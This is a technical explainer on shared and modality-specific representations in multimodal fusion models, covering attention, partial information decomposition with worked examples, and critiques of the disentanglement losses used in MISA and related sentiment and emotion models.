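# Shared and modality-specific representations in multimodal fusion, and what attention maps can show about them

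## Modalities, fusion, attention, and what shared and specific mean

Multimodal machine learning studies models that take in more than one type of data, or modality, such as text with images or video with sound. Two modalities that record the same thing usually overlap. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "our dog Biscuit at the seaside" both indicate that there is a dog. Researchers call the information that modalities have in common "shared" (some papers write "invariant" or "common") and the information that only one of them contains "specific" (or "private"). The shape of the dog's ears is specific to the photograph, and the name Biscuit is specific to the caption.

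The distinction between shared and specific content matters in practice. If a camera fails, a model can recover from the microphone only the information the two had in common. Many models therefore represent shared and specific content separately, and papers proposing them often plot attention weights as evidence that one or the other drove a prediction. To judge that evidence, a reader has to know what an attention weight is and which of several meanings of "shared" the paper uses.

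### One speaker, three modalities

Suppose someone on video says "well, that went brilliantly", and a model has to judge the feeling behind it. The words, the face and the voice are three different modalities. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses datasets of similar clips, including MOSEI, which has about 22,000 opinion videos with sentiment scores from −3 to +3, and MUSTARD, which has 690 utterances from television shows labelled for sarcasm.

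A neural network computes with numbers, so a component called an encoder turns each modality into one or more vectors, called representations. Fusion combines the representations of several modalities into one prediction. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) distinguishes feature-level fusion, where the model joins the vectors before it predicts anything, from decision-level fusion, where the model makes a separate prediction from each modality and then combines the predictions. The choice matters for the sarcastic speaker above. The words alone suggest a happy speaker, and the flat voice alone suggests an unhappy one. Averaging the two predictions gives a neutral result, which is wrong because the clash between words and voice reveals the sarcasm.

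### Attention

A clip usually reaches the fusion step as many vectors: one for each word, one for each video frame, one for each slice of sound. Researchers call these units tokens. Attention is an operation that computes a new vector for one token as a weighted average of vectors from a set of tokens. It is the core of the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that most current language and vision-language models use. In matrix form:

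Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Learned matrices multiply each token's vector to produce a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a folder, and a value like the folder's contents. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors have large magnitudes and point the same way. Dot products vary more when the vectors have more entries. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the dot product is d, the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works well. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1 in each row.

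If d = 4 and the query from the word "brilliantly" has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of three video frames, dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for "brilliantly" is 0.67 times the value of the first frame, plus 0.24 times the value of the second, plus 0.09 times the value of the third. An attention map is the table of all such weights, with a row for each query and a column for each key, or a picture of that table. Each weight is a share in an average, and researchers disagree about whether a large share means a large effect on the prediction.

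A layer normally runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads produces 384 attention maps for a single clip, so any one picture in a paper shows either a selection or an average of them.

In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so each word of a transcript receives a mixture of content from the words of that transcript. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence, and the keys and values from another. When words supply the queries and video frames supply the keys and values, each word receives a mixture of content from the frames. Swapping the roles gives a different map, with a row for each frame instead of each word, so "the attention between text and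 video" is ambiguous unless it is clear which modality supplies the queries.

Many current systems have no separate cross-attention. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design as a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The projector converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside its word vectors. Image and text tokens form one sequence, and ordinary self-attention over it mixes the modalities.

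### Three things that "shared" can mean

In a paper, a "shared representation" of the face and the voice may mean that their vectors carry the same information, that they lie close together in the vector space, or that one encoder with one set of weights produced both. None of these claims implies the others, and treating them as interchangeable causes a good deal of confusion.

Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, yet distinct*, define what it means for information to be the same across modalities. They assume a hidden variable s that is identical for all modalities and a further variable wₘ for each modality m. The data of modality m are xₘ = fₘ(s, wₘ), where fₘ is smooth and invertible. A representation captures the shared part if it equals hₘ(s) for some invertible function hₘ, so that s and the representation can each be recovered exactly from the other. It then holds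 "all and only" the information about s. If it misses some of this information, shared content ends up in the specific representation. If it holds too much, specific content has entered the shared one. Both faults are called leakage.

The assumption is strong, because a real face and voice usually express correlated moods and seldom identical ones. Vo and colleagues note that shared and specific content are often entangled in real data, and that a representation then cannot preserve all the shared content without also including some specific content. The definition's ideal may therefore not exist for a given dataset.

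The definition does not require the modalities' representations to be close, because each modality has its own function hₘ, and these may differ. Suppose a face encoder outputs +1 for a good mood and −1 for a bad one, and a separate voice encoder does the reverse. Each number determines the other, so they carry the same information, yet they always have opposite signs. More generally, mutual information, the standard measure of how much information two variables share, does not change under an invertible transformation of either variable, as Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of 170 recent studies.

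Representations can also be close together, which the field calls alignment, without sharing any information. Suppose a face encoder outputs the vector (10, a) and a voice encoder outputs (10, b), where a and b are the results, 0 or 1, of two unrelated coin flips. The vectors are at most 1 apart, and their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction) is at least 0.995, yet the face vector gives no information about b. In the extreme case, called collapse, both encoders output the same constant vector for every input, so they are perfectly aligned but carry no information. To prevent this, contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together, also includes a term that spreads the representations out.

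Common weights guarantee neither close outputs nor common information. For example, an encoder that copies its input, applied to one person's face and a stranger's voice, gives outputs that are neither close nor informative about each other. Common information does not require common weights either. The model of Vo and colleagues produces its shared representations with a separate small network for each modality. To save parameters, its decoders for the specific representations share all weights except those in their last layers, although their inputs are designed to contain exactly what the modalities do not have in common.

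In practice, researchers often use one sense of "shared" as a proxy for another. *Modality Disentangled Learning for Incomplete Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) minimises the distance between the shared representations of different modalities to make them capture shared information. But identical constant outputs would also minimise this distance while carrying no information. The model's classifier works against this collapse because it needs informative input, but it also receives the specific representations, which might be informative enough on their own.

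CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, shows how hard it is to infer what information vectors contain from their geometry. Its image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of their common space, an effect called the modality gap. Wen and colleagues report two explanations from the literature. The first is that the training objective itself pushes the two groups of vectors apart. The second is that the objective gives the model no reason to discard content specific to one modality, and this leftover content creates the gap. If the first explanation is right, we can infer little from the distance between the groups about what the vectors have in common.

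### Information in bits

The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It measures in bits how much knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be whether the speaker is happy, with even odds, so that the uncertainty is one bit. If the voice always gives the answer away, I(X; Y) = 1. If the voice has nothing to do with happiness, then p(x, y) = p(x) p(y) for every pair, every logarithm is zero, and so is I(X; Y).

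Now let the voice match the feeling nine times in ten. Each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.45 where independence would give 0.25, a ratio of 1.8. Each mismatch has probability 0.05, a ratio of 0.2. The sum is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time thus supplies only about half of the bit. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats, where one bit is 0.693.)

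For two modalities X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, I(X₁, X₂; Y) measures the information about Y that the modalities provide together. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) points out that this total does not show whether the useful information lies in both modalities, in one of them, or only in their combination. Earlier work tried to measure the overlap as I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | Y), where the second term is the mutual information between the two modalities once Y is known. This difference can be negative, and a negative overlap is hard to interpret.

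### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer proposed a finer account in 2010, partial information decomposition, or PID. It splits the total into four parts. Redundancy R is information about the target that either modality supplies alone. Uniqueness U₁ is information that only X₁ supplies, and U₂ is information that only X₂ supplies. Synergy S is information that appears only when one has both. The parts satisfy

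- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S
- I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

The older measure of overlap equals redundancy minus synergy (R − S), which is why it can be negative. It is zero when redundancy and synergy are both absent, but also when they are both large and equal.

The three quantities on the left can be estimated from the data, but there are four unknowns on the right, as *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) also notes, so the equations have no unique solution. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, one for warm words and one for a warm tone, and let Y be 1 only when both are 1 (the logical AND). Each bit alone gives 0.31 bits about Y, and the two together give 0.81. One solution is R = 0, U₁ = U₂ = 0.31 and S = 0.19. Another is R = 0.31, U₁ = U₂ = 0 and S = 0.5. Every value of R between these two also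 gives a solution. More data would not help choose among them, because the choice depends on how redundancy is defined.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, brought PID into mainstream multimodal research and adopted a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues from 2014. The idea is that redundancy and uniqueness should depend only on how each modality relates to the label, and that only synergy should depend on how the modalities occur together. So one keeps the two tables p(x₁, y) and p(x₂, y) fixed and considers every joint distribution q that agrees with both, however it pairs x₁ with x₂. Then

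- R is the largest value of I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | Y) over all such q,
- U₁ is the smallest value of I(X₁; Y | X₂) over all such q, and U₂ the smallest value of I(X₂; Y | X₁),
- S is the true total I(X₁, X₂; Y) minus the smallest total that any such q gives.

For AND, we can find the extreme q by hand. Let the two bits always be equal: both 0 with Y = 0 half of the time, both 1 with Y = 0 a quarter of the time, and both 1 with Y = 1 a quarter of the time. Each bit still has the same joint distribution with Y. But the second bit now adds nothing to the first, so the pair gives only 0.31 bits of information about Y. No q can give less, because a pair always gives at least as much information as either bit alone. So S = 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5, R = 0.31, and both uniqueness terms are zero. Liang and colleagues report the same values for AND.

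Not everyone accepts the answer. In the real data the two bits are independent, and yet the definition finds 0.31 bits of redundancy, by way of an imagined world in which the bits always agree. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, record the complaint that the definition inflates the correlation between the sources and so overestimates redundancy. They also record a possible reply: some authors recognise a "mechanistic" redundancy, which arises from the way the target depends on the sources and needs no correlation between them. (A 0 in either bit is enough to settle that Y = 0, so in some cases the two do tell the same thing.)

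Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus on the best. They also collect theorems showing that some of the properties people want from a redundancy measure are incompatible. Williams and Beer's original measure was soon criticized for its result in a simple case, where X₁ and X₂ are independent bits and the target is the pair (X₁, X₂). It assigns one bit of redundancy because each source supplies one bit about the target, even though the two bits are different. In this case, the definition that Liang and colleagues use assigns no redundancy and gives each source one bit of unique information.

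### A worked example

Let s, a and b be independent fair bits, and let X₁ = (s, a) and X₂ = (s, b). For example, X₁ could represent a speaker's face and X₂ their voice. The bit s indicates whether the speaker is agitated, which both the face and the voice show. The bit a indicates whether the speaker is smiling, and b whether their tone is cheerful. Real smiles and tones are not independent, but assuming they are keeps the arithmetic exact.

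| Target Y | I(X₁; Y) | I(X₂; Y) | I(X₁, X₂; Y) | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (s, a) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a XOR b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For Y = (s, a), the face gives both bits of the target and the voice gives one. The equations then give U₁ = 2 − R, U₂ = 1 − R and S = R − 1. If no part can be negative, R must be at most 1 to satisfy the second equation and at least 1 to satisfy the third, so R = 1, U₁ = 1, U₂ = 0 and S = 0.

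The target a XOR b equals 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, meaning that smile and tone disagree, which is a crude model of sarcasm. Knowing only the smile or only the tone leaves a match and a mismatch equally likely, so each modality alone gives zero bits about the target. If the parts can't be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must then all be zero and the whole bit is synergy, whichever definition of redundancy is used.

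The inputs are the same in every row, and the face and the voice always share exactly one bit, s. Yet redundancy about the target is 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two, so what the inputs share can be irrelevant to the target. For the sarcasm target, a model could build a perfect shared representation that holds only s, and it would be useless for the prediction. Conversely, the inputs in the AND case are independent and share nothing, but they still have some redundancy about the target, at least under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues.

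Similarly, "specific" does not imply "unique". In the last row, the bit a is specific to the face and the prediction depends on it, but its uniqueness is zero because a has no predictive value without b. A researcher who tested whether the face's specific representation alone predicts sarcasm would find chance performance and might wrongly discard the representation.

Much multimodal training assumes that the information shared between modalities is sufficient for later tasks. Vo and colleagues point out that popular methods for aligning images with text implicitly make this assumption, which is called multi-view redundancy. It holds in the first row of the table and fails in the other three.

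Estimates on real clips suggest that both situations occur. For MOSEI, Liang and colleagues estimate 0.49 bits of uniqueness for language, 0.26 of redundancy and only 0.04 of synergy, so the sentiment lies mostly in the words. For MUSTARD, which covers sarcasm in television shows, they estimate 0.30 bits of synergy, 0.14 of redundancy and 0.01 of uniqueness for each modality, which looks a little like the XOR row.

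The estimated sizes are less reliable than their ranking. On synthetic data whose labels depended on only one kind of interaction, both estimators ranked the correct kind highest but could greatly underestimate its size. When the true value was 0.58 bits of redundancy, they found 0.16 and 0.29 bits. When it was 0.56 bits of synergy, they found 0.14 and 0.15 bits, along with some redundancy that should not have been there.

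People also have trouble separating these parts. In the *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* study, Liang, Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate them directly, and agreement on language uniqueness and on synergy was slightly below chance for all three video collections. Raters could not agree on whether a joke came from the words alone or from the words combined with the delivery.

The split also depends on how the modalities are defined. Liang and colleagues took points in a plane and treated the horizontal and vertical coordinates as two modalities, then did the same with distance and angle. The total information about the label stayed the same, but the parts changed drastically, and redundancy vanished in the second version. The same issue arises with the speaker, whose words and tone come from one sound recording. Counting them as one modality or two changes which information is classed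 as unique and which as synergistic.

### From data to models, and to single clips

The decomposition in the table describes data. Liang and colleagues call interactions "properties of data before training any models". A trained model may ignore some of the information in the data, and it may take redundant information from either source. For example, if Y = s, a model that reads s only from the face is correct on every clip, and so is a model that reads s only from the voice. Because the two models give the same answers on intact clips, those answers can't be used to distinguish them.

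The decomposition can be applied to a model by replacing the labels with the model's predictions. Liang and colleagues did this for ten types of fusion model on synthetic data and found that the models captured synergy least, with an average of 0.21 against 0.41 for redundancy. But the decomposition would report R = 1 for the model that reads only the face, because its predictions still equal s and both modalities contain s. This would make the voice look as involved as the face. Finding out what the model relies on requires changing s in the face while keeping the voice fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes.

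Xiu and colleagues profiled 26 vision-language models on four sets of multiple-choice questions about images. To learn what a model predicts from one modality, they intervened on the model by replacing the other modality's vectors with random noise of matching mean and spread. As a check, they removed the image and measured the fall in accuracy. On two of the question sets, models with more synergy lost more accuracy (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). The link was weaker on the other two (0.46 and 0.40), where models leaned more on knowledge from the language side. The researchers call their results profiles of how models behave on the datasets and describe the method as correlational.

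These figures are all averages over a dataset, whereas an attention map usually illustrates a single clip. Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to compute the decomposition for each clip. Yang and colleagues start from pointwise mutual information, log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] for one particular x and y. It can be negative, as when a smile on an unhappy speaker makes the true label look less likely. The three equations also hold for each clip, and again leave one quantity undetermined. The method therefore calculates the redundancy separately. It takes the smaller of the two modalities' surprise values, −log p(x), and subtracts the smaller of the values that remain once the label is known, −log p(x | y). The equations then give the other quantities.

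On simple logic circuits, the method closely matches the accepted values. On a food-classification dataset with 101 classes, it took about 8 minutes, while the batch estimator of Liang and colleagues took more than 16 hours. Its findings on a collection of sound and video clips are plausible. Playing the organ was the most redundant category, ripping paper was the most synergistic, and sound alone counted most for blowing one's nose.

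But the definition of redundancy is different, and it can disagree sharply with the table above. For Y = (s, a), both modalities have a surprise of 2 bits. Once Y is known, the face has 0 bits left and the voice has 1 bit. The formula gives a redundancy of 2 − 0 = 2 bits, although the voice supplies only 1 bit about the target in total. The equations then yield U₁ = 0, U₂ = −1 and S = 1. This happens because the minimum compares amounts of surprise whether or not they concern the same thing, much like the flaw that critics found in the measure of Williams and Beer. Defenders of pointwise measures accept negative parts and, as Liardi and colleagues explain, interpret them as misinformation about the target. A related weakness affects continuous vectors. Multiplying all of one modality's vectors by a constant does not change any mutual information, but it shifts that modality's surprise. This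 can change which modality has the smaller surprise, and therefore the redundancy.

The estimates also use trained classifiers' outputs in place of the unknown true probabilities, so each clip's value depends on the classifiers as well as the clip.

In *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that dataset averages hide how much clips differ. They train a network with separate components for redundant, unique and synergistic content, and a small additional network that weights each component's prediction for each clip. In their experiments on mixtures of clip types, ensembles of single-modality models did badly where synergy dominated, as expected, because synergistic information is available only when the modalities are combined. Ordinary joint training fell behind where much of the information was redundant, which they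 attribute to the easier modality limiting what the model learns from the other. The components are named after the losses used to train them, so a separate test is needed to check whether the vector labelled R actually holds redundant information.

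## Separating features with similarity, difference and reconstruction losses

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce a number called the loss. To make a representation hold one kind of content and not another, researchers usually add terms to the loss. One family of models adds three. A similarity loss draws the shared representations of different modalities together, a difference loss pushes each shared representation away from the modality-specific one, and a reconstruction loss makes the two together retain the content of the input. Researchers still use this simple method, but all three losses can reach zero in a model that has put the wrong content in each representation.

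### From latent variables to Domain Separation Networks

The split into shared and private parts is older than its neural version. A latent-variable model assumes that a few hidden numbers generated each observation and estimates those numbers from the data. Early models for paired data assumed that both modalities shared every hidden number. *Manifold Relevance Determination* (2012) credits Ek and colleagues (2008) and, independently, Klami and Kaski (2006) with adding a private space for each modality, to hold variation that has no counterpart in the other. Salzmann, Ek and colleagues (2010), in *Factorized Orthogonal Latent Spaces*, found such models very sensitive to their settings and, as the title indicates, kept the spaces orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Jia, Salzmann and Darrell (2010), in *Factorized Latent Spaces with Structured Sparsity*, let a hidden number belong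 to any subset of the modalities. *Manifold Relevance Determination* softened the division further by letting a hidden number matter more to the shared part than to the private part without belonging wholly to either.

Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, applied the split to deep networks and to a different problem. Computer-generated images come with free labels, but a classifier trained on them often does badly on real photographs. The two collections are called domains. In a Domain Separation Network, one encoder with common weights processes images from both domains and produces a shared vector, and a separate encoder for each domain produces a private vector. A decoder rebuilds the image from the sum of the two vectors. The classifier receives only the shared vector, so that background, lighting and noise can go into the private one without disturbing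 the classification. The loss is

L = L_task + α L_recon + β L_difference + γ L_similarity,

where α, β and γ set how much each extra term counts.

For the similarity term, Bousmalis and colleagues tried two methods. One measures a statistical distance between the shared vectors of the two domains. The other trains a second classifier to tell which domain a shared vector came from, while training the encoder to make that classifier fail. Both methods have to compare whole collections of vectors because a computer-generated traffic sign has no matching photograph.

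Private encoders improved accuracy by varying amounts. On a transfer from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, accuracy was 83.2 per cent with private encoders and 77.4 per cent with the same kind of adversarial training without them. On a transfer from synthetic to real traffic signs, it was 93.1 per cent with them and 92.9 per cent without.

### MISA step by step

*MISA* (Hazarika, Zimmermann and Poria, 2020) applies the design to modalities instead of domains. The model predicts the sentiment of a short video clip from the speaker's words, face and voice, and many later papers use it as a baseline.

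Each modality m first becomes a single vector uₘ. BERT, a pretrained language model, does this for the transcript, and recurrent networks do it for measurements of the face and voice. An encoder with the same weights for all modalities turns each uₘ into a shared vector cₘ. Three further encoders, one per modality, produce the specific vectors pₘ. That makes six vectors per clip. The fusion step treats them as six tokens, applies self-attention, joins the outputs end to end and passes them to a final network that predicts the score. The loss has the same form as before:

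L = L_task + α L_sim + β L_diff + γ L_recon.

The similarity loss is the average, over the three pairs of modalities, of a distance called central moment discrepancy (CMD). For two sets of vectors X and Y whose entries lie between a and b,

CMD(X, Y) = ‖E(X) − E(Y)‖ / |b − a| + Σₖ ‖Cₖ(X) − Cₖ(Y)‖ / |b − a|ᵏ, where k runs from 2 to K.

E(X) is the mean of each coordinate and Cₖ(X) is its k-th central moment, the average of (x − mean)ᵏ. The second central moment is the variance and the third measures lopsidedness. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate between 0 and 1, and four clips give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the face and 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for the voice. The means differ by 0.2 and the central moments are equal, so the CMD is 0.2. In the plots of Hazarika and colleagues, a shared encoder trained without this loss placed words, faces and voices in separate regions of the space.

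The difference loss is built from terms of the form

‖Cₘᵀ Pₘ‖²,

where the rows of the matrices Cₘ and Pₘ are the shared and specific vectors of the clips in a training batch, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries. Each entry of the product takes one shared coordinate and one specific coordinate, multiplies them clip by clip and adds the results. Since Hazarika and colleagues first shift the matrices to zero mean and scale them, an entry works much like a correlation. The penalty stops the two encoders from producing copies of the same content. There are three such terms, one per modality, and three more that compare the specific vectors of different modalities. Domain Separation Networks have no counterpart to these last three, because a correlation across domains would need matched images.

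The reconstruction loss is

L_recon = ⅓ Σₘ ‖uₘ − D(cₘ + pₘ)‖² / d,

where D is a decoder and d is the length of the vectors. It prevents a trivial solution to the difference loss. A specific encoder could output a vector that is uncorrelated with the shared one simply because it has nothing to do with the clip.

MISA also differs in how it makes predictions from the Domain Separation Network, on which it is modeled. A Domain Separation Network's classifier does not receive the private vector, so it cannot use any content encoded there. MISA's final network receives all six vectors, so the prediction can be equally good whichever vector holds a given piece of information. The task loss therefore does little to sort content into the right vectors, and the sorting depends mainly on the other loss terms.

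### What the losses contribute to accuracy

Hazarika and colleagues retrained the model with one loss switched off at a time. They also trained a baseline with one ordinary encoder per modality and no separation. Their main dataset, MOSI, has 2,199 clips from 93 YouTube monologues. MOSI and MOSEI both score sentiment from −3 to +3, and the figures for both are average absolute errors. On UR_FUNNY, the model predicts whether a line from a TED talk is a joke.

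| Version | MOSI error | MOSEI error | UR_FUNNY accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.783 | 0.555 | 70.6 |
| No similarity loss | 0.807 | 0.566 | 69.3 |
| No difference loss | 0.824 | 0.565 | 69.3 |
| No reconstruction loss | 0.794 | 0.559 | 69.7 |
| No separation | 0.810 | 0.568 | 69.2 |

The full model is best in every column, but the gaps are small. The largest gap on MOSI is 0.041, less than one per cent of the six-point scale, whereas removing the words raises the error to 1.450. On MOSI, the model without a difference loss does worse than the baseline that does not separate features, so using two encoders per modality does not help by itself.

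The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so gaps of this size are hard to judge. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Subspaces Disentanglement for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, list MISA's error on MOSI as 0.754 when the words, face and voice are synchronised and 0.742 when they are not. The second figure is 0.041 below the original paper's figure, a difference as large as the contribution of the most important loss.

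Even a large and reliable gain would not show that the representations contain the information they are named for, since an extra loss can improve a model simply by regularizing it. As more direct evidence, Hazarika and colleagues report that all three losses fall during training, on both the training and validation clips, and conclude that the model is learning the representations as designed. How much this proves depends on what a low loss guarantees.

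### Shuffling the pairs

CMD compares distributions, so shuffling which face goes with which voice never changes the similarity loss. In the example with four clips, subtracting 0.2 from each voice value gives face and voice the same four values, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The CMD is then zero for all 24 possible orders of the voice values, though only one order gives each speaker's face and voice the same number. A low similarity loss therefore can't show that the shared vectors of a clip have anything in common. CMD also handles each coordinate separately, so it does not measure how the coordinates of a vector vary together.

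The similarity loss does not depend on how samples are paired. This was not a problem for Domain Separation Networks, whose data had no pairs, but in multimodal data only the pairing makes content shared.

Most of MISA's other terms ignore it too. Reconstruction and the difference terms within a modality never combine two modalities. Only the task loss and the three terms that compare specific vectors across modalities depend on which face belongs to which voice, and they aren't enough to force a correct separation. Take the speaker from the worked example above, where the face shows agitation s and smile a, the voice shows agitation s and cheerful tone b, and all three are independent. Code each as +1 or −1. Suppose the first stage of the network outputs (a, s) for the face and (s, b) for the voice, and suppose the shared encoder keeps the first entry and the specific encoders keep the second:

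| | Shared vector | Specific vector |
|---|---|---|
| Face | (a, 0) | (0, s) |
| Voice | (s, 0) | (0, b) |

Over many clips, every loss is at its minimum.

- The similarity loss is zero, because a and s are both +1 half of the time and −1 the other half.
- The difference loss is zero, because a and s are independent, s and b are independent, and the two specific vectors hold s and b.
- The reconstruction loss is zero, because each pair of vectors adds up to the original.
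- The final network receives a, s and b, so it can predict anything that the face and voice together determine.

Yet the two "shared" vectors are unrelated to each other, and s, the one thing the face and voice have in common, is in the face's specific vector. The correct arrangement, with s in both shared vectors, reaches exactly the same loss. Training may well find the correct arrangement more often, but the loss doesn't favor it. A plot in which the shared vectors of different modalities overlap doesn't show which arrangement the model learned either, because shuffling the clips would leave the plot unchanged.

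The remedy is to compare the shared vectors of the same clip. *Modality Disentangled Learning for Incomplete Multimodal Emotion Recognition*, whose model is called PriMD, uses the squared distance between them, as do Meng and colleagues. In the faulty arrangement above, (a − s)² is 0 for half of the clips and 4 for the other half, an average of 2, while the correct arrangement gives 0. This loss is also stricter, because it penalises shared vectors that carry the same information in different forms.

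### Uncorrelated but dependent

The difference loss can also miss information that the shared and specific vectors have in common, because it penalizes only covariance. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, standing for a negative, neutral or positive mood. Then x² is 1 if the speaker feels something and 0 if not. Both x and x · x² = x³ average 0, so the covariance of x and x² is zero. But x determines x², so knowing x removes all 0.92 bits of uncertainty about x². A model could put x in the shared vector and x² in the specific one without any penalty for this leakage.

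The orthogonality penalty measures only linear correlation, the degree to which one quantity rises or falls in proportion to another, so a low penalty does not guarantee that the features are independent. Zero correlation implies independence when all variables are jointly Gaussian, but nothing makes the outputs of a neural network Gaussian. *Multi-view Learning as a Nonparametric Nonlinear Inter-Battery Factor Analysis* (2016), from the latent-variable tradition, concluded that orthogonality between subspaces "lacks theoretical support" as a constraint on a probabilistic model.

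Some versions of the penalty are even weaker. *EviDep* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the severity of depression from sound and video with the same combination of CMD, orthogonality and reconstruction losses, but its orthogonality term is the squared cosine between each recording's shared and specific vectors. If the shared vector is (s, 0) and the specific vector is (0, s), the cosine is zero for every recording, although the two vectors contain the same information. MISA's penalty would be large here, because it compares every shared coordinate with every specific one across the batch.

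### Features that only two modalities share

With three modalities, a cue can appear in two of them but not the third, so it is neither shared by all nor specific to one. Meng and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic speaker, much like the earlier one, whose voice and face both convey a negative feeling while the words do not. MISA's losses discourage both ways of representing this cue. If it goes into the specific vectors of both face and voice, these become correlated and the difference loss rises. If it goes into the shared vectors, the shared vector for the words has to have the same distribution, although the words don't convey the feeling.

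The Tri-Subspaces model adds a third type of representation for cues that two of the three modalities share, much as Jia and colleagues did for latent variables in 2010. It has one encoder for all three modalities, one for each pair and a private one for each modality, which gives seven spaces. Covering every combination of five modalities would take 31. The paper calls the pairwise content "synergies", but in partial information decomposition a cue that both face and voice supply is redundancy.

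Training adds five losses to the task loss. Two are squared distances between vectors from the same clip, one in the common space and one in the pairwise spaces. An orthogonality penalty separates the three types of space within a modality, and an independence penalty separates the private vectors of different modalities. The fifth loss trains a small classifier to identify which type of space a vector came from, and trains the encoders to make the types easy to tell apart.

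| Version | MOSI error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.691 |
| No pairwise spaces | 0.705 |
| No orthogonality penalty | 0.708 |
| No space classifier | 0.721 |
| No separation | 0.722 |
| Task loss only | 0.735 |

These numbers are easier to interpret than MISA's, because Meng and colleagues averaged five runs with different random starting points and report a standard deviation of 0.005 for the full model. The pairwise spaces reduce the error by 0.014, nearly three times that spread, so the gain is probably real, though tiny on a six-point scale.

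The losses that keep the spaces apart also have weaknesses. The classifier can tell the spaces apart by any constant difference between them. If every common vector had a 5 in its first coordinate and every private vector a 0, the classifier would always be right, even if the remaining coordinates held the same content. The orthogonality penalty, as printed, does not shift the vectors to zero mean, and the pairwise and private encoders end in a function whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. A sum of products of positive numbers is near zero only if, in every clip, at least one of the two numbers is near zero. This part of the penalty therefore favours coordinates that are never active together. Such coordinates are not independent, because whenever one is active the other must be near zero.

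Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Disentangled Representation Learning for Multimodal Affective Analysis*, also divide features into three parts, but choose different ones: shared content, specific content that bears on the label, and specific content that does not. Their model excludes the third part from fusion because it can mislead. In their example, a woman recommends a film with evident pleasure in her face and voice, but her words include "messed up". To keep the parts independent, they replace orthogonality with a kernel-based penalty, which can detect dependence that orthogonality misses, such as that between x and x².

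### Kernel penalties

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares similarities between clips instead of the coordinates themselves. For a batch of N clips, one table K records how similar the shared vectors of every two clips are, and another table L does the same for the specific vectors. Then

HSIC = Tr(K C L C) / (N − 1)²,

where multiplying by C subtracts the row and column averages, and Tr, the trace, here adds up the products of matching entries. If clips with similar shared vectors also tend to have similar specific vectors, the sum is large.

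HSIC depends on the kernel used to measure similarity. A Gaussian kernel defines the similarity of two vectors as exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ sets the scale. With this kernel, HSIC in large samples is zero only if the two representations are independent. For x and x², with σ = 1 and the three values of x equally common, it is about 0.014, so the penalty detects the leakage. A linear kernel uses the dot product as the similarity, which reduces HSIC to the sum of squared covariances, and this is zero for x and x². PriMD applies the Gaussian version between the shared and specific parts of each modality. The Tri-Subspaces model applies the linear version between private parts, so its independence penalty measures only linear correlation.

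PriMD recognises emotions when some modalities are missing. Separating shared from modality-specific content should be especially useful here, because only shared content can be recovered from the remaining modalities. On IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations with four emotion classes, average accuracy over six combinations of missing modalities was 77.4 per cent, compared with 75.0 for a version of matched size that did not separate the two kinds of content. The standard deviations were about half a point. With only one of the two separating losses, the distance or the independence penalty, accuracy was between 75 and 76 per cent. The gain is larger relative to the noise than in the sentiment models, but it is also a gain in accuracy, which does not measure what the vectors contain.

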